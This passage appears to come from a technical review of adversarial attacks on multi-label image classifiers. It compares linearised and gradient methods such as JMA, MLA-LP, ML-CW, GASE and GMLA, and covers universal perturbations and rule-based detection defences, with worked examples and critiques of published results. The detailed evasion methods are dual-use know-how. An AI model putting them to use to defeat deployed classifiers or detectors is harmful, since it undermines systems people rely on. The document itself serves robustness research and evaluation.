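*Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) instead measures linearity as the mean squared gap between the actual scores and a straight line from the original score to the score at twice the smallest perturbation that causes an error. This measures how straight the response is overall, but it could miss a sharp change of slope very close to the image, and such a change would make the Jacobian's prediction wrong.

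Another option is to count how many of the predicted flips occur. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) does something similar for small changes to a language model's weights, where the linear approximation reproduced 89.7% of the changes in the model's top choice.

### Repeating the linearisation

When one step isn't enough, the evaluator can recompute the Jacobian at the altered image and continue from there. If the step limit is adjustable, this is a trust-region method. The method needs a single measure of progress, and the total shortfall on the label constraints, used above for infeasible problems, works well.

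1. Run the network on the current image and compute the logits and the Jacobian.
2. Solve the linear programme with an extra limit Δ on how far any pixel value may move in this round. Measure t from the original image, so that small steps can't add up unnoticed. If no step within Δ meets all the constraints, minimise the total shortfall instead.
3. Run the network on the result, and divide the actual reduction in the total shortfall by the predicted reduction.
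4. If this ratio is below about 0.25, go back to the previous image, halve Δ and solve again with the same Jacobian. If it is above about 0.75, keep the step and double Δ. Otherwise, keep the step and leave Δ alone.
5. After keeping a step, return to the start with the new image.
6. Stop when the network gives the target pattern, when Δ becomes negligible or when the rounds run out, and record which of these happened.
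7. If the attack succeeded, search along the line back towards the original image for a smaller perturbation that still gives the pattern.

In the toy network, the first step of 0.1 leaves the logit at 0.04. The new Jacobian row is (3.2, −2), so a further change of 0.0077 in both values brings the logit to 0.0002. The total change is 0.1077, within 0.0001 of the exact minimum. Adding a small margin would take the logit below 0.

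The final search usually tests the midpoint of the line, keeps the half where failure changes to success, and repeats. Six tests locate that change to within 1/64 of the line's length. With several labels, the target label pattern may appear, vanish and reappear along the line, so the search returns a working image but not always the one with the smallest perturbation.

### JMA's evidence on step size

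JMA follows a simpler version of this procedure. According to its pseudocode, each round computes the full least-squares perturbation and tests it. If the perturbation fails, the attack returns to where the round began, moves a distance ε in the same direction and recomputes the Jacobian. JMA has no ratio test and never changes ε. Tondi and colleagues say the final search extends back to the original image, but in the pseudocode it covers only the last step.

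They attacked 200 images from VOC2012 on InceptionV3, a convolutional network, with target patterns that required about two flips on average. All four step sizes succeeded on every image:

| Step ε | Average updates | Updates before the six-step closing search |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 29.94 | 23.94 |
| 0.1 | 17.50 | 11.50 |
| 0.5 | 7.51 | 1.51 |
| 1 | 6.42 | 0.42 |

At the largest step, the images needed an average of 0.42 extra updates, so at least 58% of them needed only the first Jacobian. Tondi and colleagues conclude that the local linearity assumption is valid. The result shows that the first direction was often good enough to flip about two labels and keep the other 18 unchanged, but not that the logits moved by the predicted amounts, because a flip also succeeds if its logit moves further than predicted.

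The fall in updates from one row to the next is even weaker evidence. Counting the final successful round, the number of rounds multiplied by ε is about 1.25 for the first three step sizes and 1.42 for the last. We would expect this if the images had to move a similar distance each time and longer steps covered it in fewer rounds. Similarly, Tondi and colleagues explain in a footnote that a weak step may fail, and so require more rounds, even where a one-shot attack is possible.

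Large steps worked less well on other networks. With a step size of 1, the attack needed 5.84 updates before the final search on ResNet-50 and 2.48 on ViT-B/16, a transformer. On ResNet-50, doubling the step size from 0.5 to 1 saved only one update, so progress was no longer proportional to step size.

Increasing the step size from 0.05 to 1 also raised the reported distortion fifteenfold on InceptionV3 and twelvefold on ResNet-50, but hardly changed it on ViT-B/16.

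With five random flips on InceptionV3, steps of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 gave exact success rates of 0.49, 0.82 and 0.95. The cap of 200 rounds is a simpler explanation for this increase than the one Tondi and colleagues suggest, which is that larger steps can carry the image to a place where the network is closer to linear. In 200 rounds, an attack with a step of 0.05 can move the image by at most 10 units, compared with 40 for a step of 0.2.

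The test of flipping all 20 labels supports the simpler explanation. With the step fixed at 0.5, raising the cap from 1,000 to 2,000 rounds increased the success rate from 3% to 26%. An evaluator who reports a low success rate for a small step should therefore say how many attacks were still making progress when they stopped.

MLA-LP also needs repeated rounds. In the two-flip test, Tondi and colleagues allowed up to 100, and successful attacks took about 50 on InceptionV3, 11 on ResNet-50 and 6 on ViT-B/16.

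### How repeated attacks fail

JMA failed on some images because of rank loss, meaning that the Jacobian's rows were dependent. The clearest sign of rank loss is a row of zeros or a smallest singular value close to zero. Singular values measure how strongly the Jacobian responds in different directions. Unusually large least-squares steps can be an earlier warning.

In the one-unit network above, the first step's ratio of 0.89 looks fine, but the step switches the unit off and leaves a Jacobian row of (0, 0). The linear programme then has no solution that flips the label. A row of zeros would do no harm for a guarded label. An evaluator can return to an earlier image and take a shorter step, which might lead to a region where the label still responds. In this example nothing would help, because the logit can't fall below 0.1.

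If the ratio is poor for the perturbation the solver returned but close to 1 for the perturbation left after clipping, clipping is the problem. The linear approximation is accurate, but the attack has lost part of its perturbation. Putting the pixel limits into the linear programme prevents this. In Szymkowiak and colleagues' median photograph, only 0.03% of the values were exactly 0 or 1, so clipping should rarely explain why a very small perturbation fails. It matters more for larger perturbations and for images with large black or white areas.

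Rounding to whole brightness steps produces a similar symptom, where the attack works on the unrounded values but fails on the saved file. Bastani and colleagues found that rounding often undid their attacks, and when they generated images for further training, they required the target class's logit to lead by 3.

Oscillation occurs when fixing one label repeatedly breaks another. The same labels alternate between right and wrong, successive steps point in opposite directions, and the total shortfall stops decreasing.

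Suppose one pixel value x determines two labels. The first has the logit arctan(10(x − 0.5)) and is present when x is at least 0.5. The second has the logit arctan(10(0.45 − x)) and is present when x is at most 0.45. The attacker wants both absent, so x must be between 0.45 and 0.5. Solving the linearised problem at x = 0.7 lowers x to 0.146, which removes the first label. The linear approximation gives a logit of −0.43 for the second label, but the actual logit is 1.25, so that label appears. Linearising again at x = 0.146 gives an increase of 1.28 to remove it, which would take x past its upper limit of 1.

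In the first step, the second label's logit moved 3.2 times as far as predicted. The total shortfall rose from 1.11 to 1.25 instead of falling to 0, a ratio of −0.13, so the procedure above would reject the step and halve the limit. The next attempt lowers x to 0.423, where the second label is present with a logit of only 0.26. One more round raises x to 0.451, where both labels are absent.

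## Which label patterns can be reached

Some target patterns need a much larger perturbation than others, even when every label starts equally far from its threshold. Much of the difference comes from the angles between the labels' Jacobian rows.

### Two labels and the angle between their rows

In the four-pixel example, the rows for "car" and "dog" point in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.77. Suppose each logit is 0.5 from its threshold. If both labels are absent, the attacker can add both by changing each pixel value by at most 0.167, because the change that adds "dog" also raises the logit for "car" past its threshold. If "dog" is present, replacing it with "car" requires changes of up to 0.375 per pixel value.

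Suppose two rows have the same length and both logits must move by the same amount. The smallest perturbation that flips both labels then has a Euclidean norm √(2/(1 + c)) times that of the smallest perturbation that flips one. Here c is the cosine of the angle between the rows if both logits move in the same direction, and the negative of that cosine if they move in opposite directions. For rows with a cosine of 0.8, switching both labels off takes a perturbation 1.05 times as large as switching off one, while switching one off and the other on takes a perturbation 3.16 times as large. For perpendicular rows, the ratio is 1.41 in both cases.

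Guarding a label takes a smaller perturbation than flipping it the other way. If c is −0.8, moving the first logit by 1 pushes the guarded logit 0.8 towards its threshold. If the guarded logit starts more than 0.8 from its threshold, guarding it doesn't increase the norm. If it starts at its threshold, guarding it multiplies the norm by 1/√(1 − c²), or 1.67.

Even if every pair of labels can be flipped together, a set of three or more may not be. For example, the directions that flip three labels might lie in a plane at 120 degrees to each other. Any two of the labels can then be flipped together with a step twice as long as one label needs, but all three can't. The three directions sum to zero, so any step that moves two labels toward flipping moves the third away from it.

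An evaluator who has the Jacobian can compute these cosines for the image. Some attacks instead use label correlation, or how often two labels appear together in photographs, which is a less direct guide. In *Multi-Label Adversarial Attack Based on Label Correlation*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2023) target the label most correlated with the attacked one, and report high success with small perturbations. By the formula above, aligned rows reduce the perturbation needed if the two labels change in the same direction and increase it if one replaces the other.

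### The most flips within a fixed budget

So far the attacker has chosen a pattern and looked for the smallest perturbation. The reverse problem fixes the budget and asks which labels can flip together, which is the case van Thiel studies. The four-pixel example is small enough to list every answer. It starts with the person present and the car and dog absent, and the margin is zero:

| Labels that flip, all others guarded | Smallest maximum norm |
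|---|---|
| Dog | 0.167 |
| Car | 0.167 |
| Car and dog | 0.167 |
| Person | 0.25 |
| Person and dog | 0.25 |
| Person, car and dog | 0.3 |
| Person and car | 0.357 |

With a budget of 0.3, an attacker can reach every label pattern except the one that flips only the person and the car. Flipping all three labels (person, car and dog) takes a smaller perturbation, because the dog tends to appear with the car.

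With more labels, the evaluator needs a way to search. Let yᵢ be +1 if label i is present now and −1 if it is absent, and let qᵢ be 1 if the label flips and 0 if it doesn't. For a budget ε on the maximum norm, the problem is

maximise Σqᵢ
subject to −yᵢ(zᵢ + Jᵢr) ≥ m − Mᵢ(1 − qᵢ) for every label i,
yᵢ(zᵢ + Jᵢr) ≥ m − Mᵢqᵢ for every label i,
−ε ≤ rⱼ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xⱼ + rⱼ ≤ 1 for every pixel value j,
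qᵢ = 0 or 1 for every label i.

Here m is a margin no larger than any label's distance from its threshold, and Mᵢ is a number large enough to cancel a constraint. If qᵢ is 1, the first line forces a flip and the second has no effect. If qᵢ is 0, the second line prevents a flip and the first has no effect. Under the budget, logit i can move by at most ε‖Jᵢ‖₁, so Mᵢ = m + |zᵢ| + ε‖Jᵢ‖₁ is large enough.

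This is a mixed-integer problem because the pixel changes can take any value in a range, while each qᵢ must be 0 or 1. Allowing fractions would turn it back into a linear programme, but the answer could be meaningless. If the budget is just enough to flip each of 20 labels separately, the relaxed programme assigns the unaltered image half a flip per label, or ten flips in total.

A standard solver uses branch and bound. It fixes some of the qᵢ, solves the relaxed programme for the rest, and discards a branch if this optimistic count is no better than the count for the best pattern found so far. In the worst case it has to try every combination. The evaluator can shorten the search by first removing every label whose logit is further from the threshold than ε‖Jᵢ‖₁, since no perturbation within the budget can flip it in the linearised problem.

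### Greedy search

Yang, Han and Zhang (2020), in *Characterizing the Evasion Attackability of Multi-label Classifiers*, study this problem on the real network with a Euclidean budget. They define a classifier's "attackability" for an image as the largest number of labels that an attack can flip. Solving the problem exactly is NP-hard, so they build the set of flipped labels one label at a time.

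The simplest version of their search tries adding each remaining label, runs a full attack for each candidate, and keeps one that increases the perturbation least. Reaching five flips among 20 labels takes 94 attacks. Their faster method, GASE, needs only four:

1. For every label not yet in the set, divide the size of its output by the Euclidean norm of its gradient, both at the current perturbed image.
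2. Pick at random from the labels with the smallest ratios and add that label to the set.
3. Run a targeted attack on the whole set and update the perturbation.
4. Repeat until the perturbation reaches the budget or every label is in the set.

If the output is a logit, the ratio is the distance to that label's linearised boundary, the same quantity DeepFool uses. The ratio treats each label separately, but recomputing it after every attack partly accounts for the angles between the rows. Suppose three labels have rows of length 1 and need logit changes of 1, 1.2 and 1.5. The first row has a cosine of −0.8 with the second and 0.5 with the third. Flipping the first label increases the second label's distance to 2 and reduces the third's to 1, so GASE correctly picks the third next.

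The ratio leaves out the extra perturbation needed to keep earlier flips in place. In this example, adding the second label would increase the norm by 2.48, although its ratio is 2. Yang and colleagues derive the ratio as an upper bound on the extra perturbation, but their derivation sets the multipliers of all the other labels to zero, which ignores those labels' constraints.

They also give a guarantee for the randomised greedy search, which scores a set by the number of labels minus the squared norm of the perturbation. The search should reach at least a quarter of the best possible score, which is a weaker guarantee than finding a quarter of the possible flips. For example, if the best set has 12 labels and a squared norm of 8, its score is 4, so a set of two labels with a squared norm of 1 would satisfy the guarantee. The score also depends on the pixel scale, since changing it from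 0-to-1 to 0-to-255 multiplies the squared norm by 65,025.

A more basic problem is that the proof assumes the extra perturbation needed to add a label never shrinks as the set grows. This assumption fails when rows are aligned. In the four-pixel example, the car needs some perturbation by itself but no extra perturbation once the dog is in the set. The case for GASE therefore rests on its experimental results.

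Yang and colleagues tested GASE on two image datasets, VOC2012 and a set of satellite photographs with 17 labels, and on two non-image datasets, one of spying apps and one of proteins. GASE flipped about as many labels as the slower greedy search, and sometimes more. Both clearly beat random selection, especially at small budgets. They also beat a method that measured how hard each label was to flip alone and chose the easiest ones, which suggests that interactions between labels matter in practice. Following the gradient of the total loss also did badly, because it pushed labels that were already wrong even further from the threshold.

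The same experiments tested two defences. A penalty that favours low rank in the classifier's final linear layer reduced the number of flips more than adversarial training did, and combining the two worked best. A strong penalty also made the classifier less accurate on ordinary images.

The effect may have a geometric explanation. If the final layer for 20 labels has rank 5, the logits can vary in only five independent directions, so they can produce at most about 21,700 of the 1,048,576 patterns, whatever the image. Yang and colleagues instead argue from a bound on the classifier's expected loss under attack. This bound increases with the rank and size of the weights, the loss on clean data and the attack budget. For deep networks, it includes the product of the maximum amounts by which each layer can stretch its input. Fifty layers that each stretch by 1.5 would give a factor of over 600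 million, so the bound is a poor guide to how many labels will flip in a particular network.

### Why holding other labels fixed causes conflict

Gradient attacks usually protect the non-target labels by adding a second loss that rises when any of them starts to change. In *Semantic Aware Multi Label Adversarial Attacks*, Mahmood and Elhamifar measured the angle between the gradient that flips the target labels and the gradient that keeps the rest unchanged, using OpenImages, a collection with 9,600 labels. The two gradients were strongly opposed, with most cosines at −0.8 or lower, according to the paper's *Supplementary Material*.

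Their proposed explanation is that the classifier has learned strong correlations between labels, some of them spurious. This fits the two-label case. If "bicycle" and "vehicle" have aligned rows, lowering one score while keeping the other high requires pushing the image in opposite directions.

The pattern may still be reachable despite this opposition, because part of the opposition comes from the second loss. That loss keeps rewarding the attack for making guarded labels more confident, even when they are far from their thresholds. A linear programme gives the constraints on those labels a multiplier of zero. The attack can therefore remove this part of the opposition while still guarding the labels.

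When the target and guarded gradients are strongly opposed, the paper's method, GMLA, applies the projection described earlier to the sign of the target gradient and rescales the result to the permitted maximum norm. The projection keeps the guarded labels' total loss constant to first order. Otherwise, when the cosine between the gradients is above −0.85 in the OpenImages tests, GMLA scales both gradients to the same length and follows the sign of their difference.

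Projecting a sign vector doesn't give the best step. Suppose the target gradient is (3, 2, 1), the guarded gradient is (−2, −1, 0) and no pixel value may change by more than 1. The projected step is (−0.2, 0.4, 1), which raises the target loss by 1.2. Solving a linear programme with the same condition on the guarded loss gives (−0.5, 1, 1), which raises it by 1.5. But the projection takes much less computation, and the attack repeats it many times.

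### Keeping the pattern coherent

GMLA also changes the target pattern before the attack begins. It uses a label hierarchy, in which "wheeled vehicle" might be the parent of "bicycle" and "motor vehicle". To switch a label off, the algorithm also switches off each present parent, unless that parent has another present child, and continues upwards. It treats children similarly, switching off any that have no other present parent. Switching off "bicycle" therefore also switches off "wheeled vehicle" and "vehicle", unless the scene also has another wheeled vehicle, such as a car.

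The main tests allowed a maximum change of 0.01 per pixel value. For VOC, the classifiers had 35 labels, consisting of the original 20 and 15 more general ones from WordNet, a dictionary that records which terms include others. These are the ranges for one target label across three classifiers:

| Attack | Target flipped | Flipped with coherent labels |
|---|---|---|
| Target loss only | 99.7–100% | 52.8–75.5% |
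| Target loss plus guard loss | 99.1–100% | 39.7–68.9% |
| MLA-LP | 15.8–56.1% | 2.4–6.7% |
| GMLA | 99.1–100% | 96.2–99.4% |

The attack produced more coherent results without guards than with guards that tried to hold all other labels fixed. Aligned rows explain this well, since switching off "boat" tends to lower the scores for "craft" and "vehicle" too, and the guards prevent that.

The other attacks had little chance of passing the test in the last column, because only GMLA received a target pattern that respected the hierarchy. If an attack's target removes "boat" but keeps "craft", meeting that target exactly produces an incoherent result unless something else in the image justifies "craft".

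The same guards may also have made MLA-LP's task harder. *Semantic Aware Multi Label Adversarial Attacks* attributes MLA-LP's low success to complex relationships between labels, which can leave the linear programme with no solution. When MLA-LP succeeded, it changed at most 0.5% of the unrelated labels in the tests with one or two targets, fewer than any other attack. A fairer comparison would have given MLA-LP the expanded pattern and counted infeasible problems separately.

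An ablation on OpenImages isolates the benefit of projection by giving three attacks the same expanded patterns and a maximum change of 0.05. With one original target, the attack that adds the two losses succeeded on 91.4% of the images, and GMLA succeeded on all of them. With five original targets, adding the losses succeeded on only 10.1% and GMLA on 96.5%. An attack without guards succeeded on 98.1% but flipped 0.88% of the unrelated labels, compared with 0.06% for GMLA. Out of 9,600 labels, that is roughly 84 unwanted flips instead of six.

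### Combining one vector per label

All these attacks compute a new perturbation for every image, whereas a universal perturbation is a single vector that works when added to many images. If a classifier predicts several labels, an attacker might need a different vector for every set of labels to hide. With 25 labels, there are 53,130 possible sets of five alone.

In *Compositional Targeted Multi-Label Universal Perturbations* (2025), Mahmood and Elhamifar train one perturbation vector per label and add up the vectors for whichever labels the attacker wants to flip. They require the vectors, but not the Jacobian rows, to be perpendicular to one another. One label's vector can therefore still affect another label, and the training has to deal with this.

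Each label's vector has to work in combination with the others. For label k, the points reachable from its vector uₖ by adding non-negative multiples of the other labels' vectors form a cone with its tip at uₖ. If label k flips everywhere in this cone, adding those multiples can't undo the flip. The sum u₁ + u₂ lies in the cones of labels 1 and 2, so it should flip both.

The more successful version of the training, CMLUβ, samples points from these cones:

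1. For each label k, choose some of the other labels at random and give their vectors random weights between 0 and 1.
2. Add the weighted vectors to uₖ, limit every pixel change to 0.05, and add the result to a batch of images.
3. Compute a loss that rewards flipping label k and penalises flips in labels whose vectors aren't part of the mix.
4. After going through all the labels, update the vectors using the gradients of these losses.

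The computation needed for each pass through the training images grows in proportion to the number of labels. Training a separate vector for every possible set of labels would make it grow exponentially. After training, attacking a new set only requires adding vectors and limiting the pixel changes.

For 100 of the OpenImages labels, the success rates were:

| Method | 1 label | 5 labels | 20 labels |
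|---|---|---|---|
| A vector trained for each set | 97.6% | 95.7% | 96.8% |
| Label vectors trained separately, then added | 97.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| CMLUβ | 97.3% | 95.2% | 95.2% |

Vectors that work well alone work very poorly when added together. Learning the best weights for each combination raised the success rate for five labels to only 13.4%, so poorly chosen weights explain only part of the problem. CMLUβ nearly matches vectors trained for each set of labels. With 20 targets, it flipped 1.67% of the other labels, compared with 1.47% for those vectors.

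Mahmood and Elhamifar suggest that different models often share these cones, but their evidence is mixed. On NUS-WIDE, another photograph collection, CMLUβ vectors trained on one classifier hid five labels from a second classifier in 75.4% of the images. Vectors trained on the second classifier never succeeded against the first.

### Detecting incoherent patterns

A defender can use the relationships between labels to look for attacks. *Domain Knowledge Alleviates Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Label Classifiers* (Melacci, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2022) expresses these relationships as logical rules and measures how strongly the classifier's scores violate them. For the rule "every cat is an animal", the penalty is the "cat" score multiplied by one minus the "animal" score. Scores of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.2 for "animal" give a penalty of 0.72. The defence adds up the penalties, giving more important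 rules more weight, and rejects the image if the total exceeds a threshold. In the experiments, Melacci and colleagues set the threshold to reject about 10% of the clean validation images.

This kind of rule can't detect an attack that hides both labels, because the penalty is zero when the cat's score is zero. Melacci and colleagues therefore add rules that require at least one label to be present. They also use rules that exclude combinations of labels, such as "no vehicle is an animal".

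The defence was tested on three image collections, with each rejected adversarial image counted as a correct answer. Rejection greatly improved the results when the attacker didn't know the rules and built the attack on a substitute classifier. On the animal collection, it still helped when some of the rules were left out or a few wrong ones were included.

Rejection helped less on CIFAR-100, where most of the rules link each specific label to a broader one. The attacked images often got high scores for both a wrong specific label and its matching broader label, so they broke no rule. Melacci and colleagues call such labels "paired".

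An attacker who knows the rules can add the penalty to the attack's objective. This made the attacks far more effective, and with a large enough perturbation they always avoided detection. Rejection still helped somewhat against smaller perturbations.

*Towards Effective Multi-Label Recognition Attacks via Knowledge Graph Consistency* measured how often a hierarchy check catches attacks, using three classifiers, two datasets and a maximum change of 0.004. The check flagged 84% to 95% of the successful attacks that held every other label fixed, but none of those that followed the hierarchy and held the remaining labels fixed. These rates cover only attacked images. A defender also needs to know how often the check flags clean images, since ordinary classification errors can break the hierarchy too.

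That check can miss attacks even by attackers who don't know the hierarchy. Its formal definition requires that a present parent have at least one present child, and that a parent be absent if all its children are absent. These two conditions are equivalent, and they allow an image to be labeled as a bicycle but not as a wheeled vehicle. A defender should also require every present child to have a present parent.

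A hierarchy often requires related labels to move together, which takes little perturbation when their rows are aligned. Rules that force an attacker to move aligned labels apart should require more. An evaluator can measure this by adding the rules to the mixed-integer problem. If pᵢ is 1 when label i is present after the attack and 0 otherwise, "every cat is an animal" becomes p_cat ≤ p_animal, and "no vehicle is an animal" becomes p_vehicle + p_animal ≤ 1. The evaluator then requires the target flips and minimises the maximum norm, once with the rules and once without. The difference is the extra perturbation needed by an attacker who knows the rules, at least in the linearised problem.

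## How linear programming attacks compare with gradient descent

Gradient descent combines the requirements on all the labels into a single loss and changes the pixels step by step to lower it, so it needs neither the full Jacobian nor a solver. In published tests, gradient attacks have flipped far more labels than MLA-LP. But JMA, which relies on the same linear approximation as MLA-LP, has the best results on exact target patterns.

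### ML-CW and its penalty weight

ML-CW replaces each label constraint with a penalty. In the notation used so far, it looks for the r that minimises

‖r‖ + c Σ max(0, −sᵢzᵢ(x + r)),

where the sum covers the labels in A and B. The function max(0, ·) is a hinge. It is zero while a label is on the correct side of its threshold, and grows in proportion to the distance once the label is on the wrong side. Song and colleagues apply the hinge to scores, while Tondi and colleagues describe a version on logits, as written here.

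The trade-off weight c sets how much extra perturbation to accept in order to correct a label. In the four-pixel example, with the maximum norm, the unaltered image gives the lowest total for any c below 0.1. Between 0.1 and 1/7, the best perturbation changes pixels by at most 0.167 and leaves the person label on. Above 1/7, the best perturbation is the linear programme's solution, which changes pixels by at most 0.357.

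The value 1/7 is also the multiplier of all three constraints. In general, hinge penalties give the same answer as the constraints once c exceeds every multiplier. On a linear network, ML-CW and the linear programme therefore have the same solution and differ only in how they find it.

The multipliers are unknown, so ML-CW searches for c. Song and colleagues try ten values, starting at 100,000, and run up to 1,000 steps of gradient descent for each, so one image can take 10,000 forward and backward passes. They multiply c by ten if the attack fails and halve it if the attack succeeds. ML-CW returns the perturbation that satisfies the most constraints, or the smallest of these if several tie.

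Halving c after a success helps because a very large c makes the size of r almost irrelevant while any label is wrong. The descent then corrects the labels as quickly as it can, which may make r larger than necessary.

### Sign steps with momentum

ML-CW has no limit on the size of r, which suits a search for the smallest perturbation but not a test with a fixed budget. Iterated sign-gradient attacks start from the budget. The version that van Thiel uses, MI-FGSM, repeats four operations:

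1. Compute the loss towards the target pattern, summed over all labels, and its gradient.
2. Divide the gradient by the sum of its absolute values and add the result to a running total g.
3. Change every pixel value by a small amount α, in the direction opposite to the sign of its entry in g.
4. Stop after ε/α rounds, where ε is the budget, and clip the image to the range from 0 to 1.

The attack takes only ε/α steps of size α, so no pixel value can change by more than ε. Van Thiel sets α to 1/2560, about a tenth of a brightness step. The momentum, a running total of gradients, keeps the image moving in a direction that most earlier gradients shared, even if the latest gradient points elsewhere.

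PGD, a related attack, does not use momentum. It starts from a random point near the image. If a pixel value leaves the permitted range, PGD moves it back to the edge. Unlike van Thiel's version, it can keep adjusting the image after some values have changed by the full budget.

### Fixed weights and computed multipliers

Gradient attacks and the linear programme both combine the Jacobian rows into a weighted sum. For a loss L with one term Lᵢ per label, that sum is

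∇L = Σ (∂Lᵢ/∂zᵢ) Jᵢ.

Each weight here depends only on its own label's output, whereas the multipliers in the linear programme and the least-squares problem depend on all the constrained labels.

For the unaltered image in the four-pixel example, the sizes of the weights are as follows, scaled so that the person's weight is 1:

| Source of the weights | Person (switch off) | Car (switch on) | Dog (keep off) |
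|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss | 1 | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Hinge on logits | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hinge on scores | 1 | 1.87 | 0 |
| Linear programme | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Least squares | 1 | 1.42 | 1 |

The linear programme gives the dog's guard as much weight as the two flips, because switching the car on also tends to switch the dog on. The hinge loss gives the guard no weight until the dog has switched on. Cross-entropy gives it some weight, but only because the dog's score of 0.38 is fairly close to the threshold. Under cross-entropy, a guarded label with a score of 0.01 would get a weight of 0.01, however strongly the attack pushed it upwards.

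Gradient attacks make up for this by recomputing the weights after every step. Suppose an attacker takes very small sign steps on the cross-entropy loss in this example, without momentum. The dog label appears when the largest pixel change reaches 0.167. The dog's weight keeps growing and overtakes the car's at 0.25, so the fourth pixel value stops rising and starts to fall. The attack reaches the target pattern at a largest change of about 0.5, compared with 0.357 for the linear programme. By then the person's logit is −0.75, well past its threshold, because cross-entropy keeps pushing a label's logit after the label has flipped.

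With a budget of 0.4 and only ε/α steps, the same attack stops while the dog label is still on. If the attacker continues, holding the first and third values at the budget and adjusting the other two, the dog's logit soon falls below zero and the attack succeeds. So if a sign-gradient attack fails at a given budget, the evaluator should try more steps within that budget before concluding that the pattern is unreachable.

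### The cost of a step

A gradient step takes one forward and one backward pass, however many labels there are. A linearised step needs one backward pass for each label in A or B, so computing the Jacobian for 80 labels takes as many backward passes as 80 gradient steps. On OpenImages, which has 9,600 labels, each step would take 9,600 backward passes if the attack also had to keep every non-target label unchanged.

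The linearised attack also has to solve the resulting linear programme, which can take much longer than computing the Jacobian. In Tondi and colleagues' test with about two flips, JMA took around 0.9 seconds per update with its smallest step size, while MLA-LP took about 27. If the reported time includes failed attacks that used all 100 permitted rounds, MLA-LP took closer to 19 seconds per update. Both attacks need gradients for the same 20 labels, so the linear programme probably accounts for most of the difference.

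Fixing the largest change in advance or solving the dual would shorten that calculation. The timings are therefore specific to this linear programming implementation, and a better one could be much faster.

### Tests on exact patterns

Song and colleagues were the first to compare a linearised attack (ML-DP) with gradient descent (ML-CW). In their two-flip test on VOC2007, ML-DP missed 71% of the requested flips, while ML-CW missed 5%. ML-DP also distorted the images more, with an average root-mean-square distortion of 11.07 brightness steps, compared with 2.45 for ML-CW.

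ML-DP had at most 20 rounds per image and ML-CW had up to 10,000 steps, but more rounds might not have helped ML-DP because its pseudo-inverse pulls every guarded label to its threshold. A linear programme doesn't do this, so the result is weak evidence against linear programming.

Zhou and colleagues reported much better results for MLA-LP. According to their abstract, it was competitive with existing multi-label attacks and its distortions were "significantly smaller". Tondi and colleagues point out that these tests changed only one label per image. MLA-LP also minimises the maximum norm, whereas Song and colleagues' ML-CW minimises the Euclidean norm, so comparing the attacks by their largest change to any pixel value would favour MLA-LP.

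Tondi and colleagues then tested harder patterns. These are the exact success rates and average times on VOC2012 and InceptionV3, with ranges covering different settings of the same attack:

| Labels to flip | MLA-LP | ML-CW | JMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 | 58% in 1,361 s | 100% in 470 s | 100% in 6 to 26 s |
| 5 | 0% | 90% in 420 s | 49 to 95% in 79 to 139 s |
| 10 | 0% | 30 to 72% in 499 to 2,184 s | 1 to 88% in 157 to 397 s |
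| 20 | Not tested | 0% | 0 to 26% in up to 1,677 s |

The target patterns for the test with about two flips came from the training data. The other tests flipped randomly chosen labels, which can produce combinations that no photograph shows. The sharp drop for MLA-LP between two and five flips may therefore be due to both the larger number of flips and the unusual label combinations.

The comparison is less one-sided on distortion. Tondi and colleagues give a formula for root mean square distortion, but their figures only make sense as mean squares. JMA moved the image about 24 times, with a step length of 0.05, before its final search. If the 0.0000022 printed for JMA in this test were a root mean square, the total Euclidean distance would be far shorter than one of those steps. Read as a mean square, it corresponds to a root mean square change of 0.38 brightness levels, compared with 0.64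 for ML-CW and 0.70 for MLA-LP.

With ten flips, JMA no longer has an advantage in distortion. It succeeded on 56% of the images with perturbations averaging 1.7 brightness steps, while ML-CW succeeded on 58% with an average of 1.5 steps but took nearly four times as long. At its best setting, JMA succeeded on 88% of the images, with an average of 4.2 steps. Tondi and colleagues reasonably note that the averages cover only successful attacks, and that the additional images probably needed stronger perturbations.

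JMA also did well on other networks. With ten flips, it succeeded on every image for ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and a classifier built on CLIP. ML-CW's best reported success rates on these networks were 59%, 74% and 74%, and MLA-LP never succeeded. On COCO and NUS-WIDE, which have 80 and 81 labels, JMA reached 100% with its larger step sizes, while ML-CW reached at most 21% and MLA-LP 0%.

Some of the ML-CW figures look unreliable. The results for ViT-B/16 and the CLIP classifier have identical success rates, distortion and iteration counts in all four settings and differ only in running time, so at least one set is probably a copying error. Several average times also exceed an hour, although Tondi and colleagues say they counted any attack that took more than an hour as a failure.

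Results for ML-CW also vary greatly between papers. When Song and colleagues tried to flip all 20 labels on VOC2012, ML-CW flipped 95% of them. In Tondi and colleagues' version of the test, it flipped at most 9%. Both groups used InceptionV3 but trained it with different losses, and Tondi and colleagues started the search at a trade-off weight of 0.01 or 0.5 instead of 100,000. A poor result for ML-CW on one classifier may therefore reflect the attack's settings.

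### What the per-label rate counts

Tondi and colleagues also report the average percentage of labels that each attack "successfully modified". Judging from the reported values, this rate appears to cover all 20 labels, including those that should stay unchanged, and not just the requested flips, as its name implies. If so, an attack that changed no labels would score 0.75 when five flips were requested and 0.50 when ten were. GMLA, the attack from *Semantic Aware Multi Label Adversarial Attacks*, scored 0.74 and 0.50, although it never reached the full target pattern in either case.

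MLA-LP scored 0.43 with five flips, so on average more than 11 of the 20 labels did not match the attack's target. Only five would have mismatched on the unaltered image. Even if every requested flip failed, the attack must have changed six or seven labels that it was meant to leave alone. With ten flips it scored 0.52, only slightly better than leaving the image unaltered.

On COCO, an unaltered image would already match 70 of the 80 target labels, a rate of 0.875. MLA-LP scored 0.89 on a transformer called Swin-B, which is about one more correct label than leaving the image alone. ML-CW scored between 0.76 and 0.80, so its altered images matched fewer target labels than the originals.

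### Van Thiel's fixed-budget attacks

Van Thiel's own attacks try to flip as many labels as possible within a fixed maximum norm, so they don't have to keep any labels unchanged. He attacked two types of classifier, 100 images at a time. ASL is a convolutional network trained with a loss that gives more weight to present labels, and Query2Label uses a transformer to detect each label in the image.

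The initial attack used momentum sign-gradient on the summed cross-entropy loss, with all labels as targets. On one COCO image with a budget of 0.02, 14 of the 80 labels ended with scores between 0.4 and 0.5. The attack had used much of its budget to raise these scores without flipping the labels.

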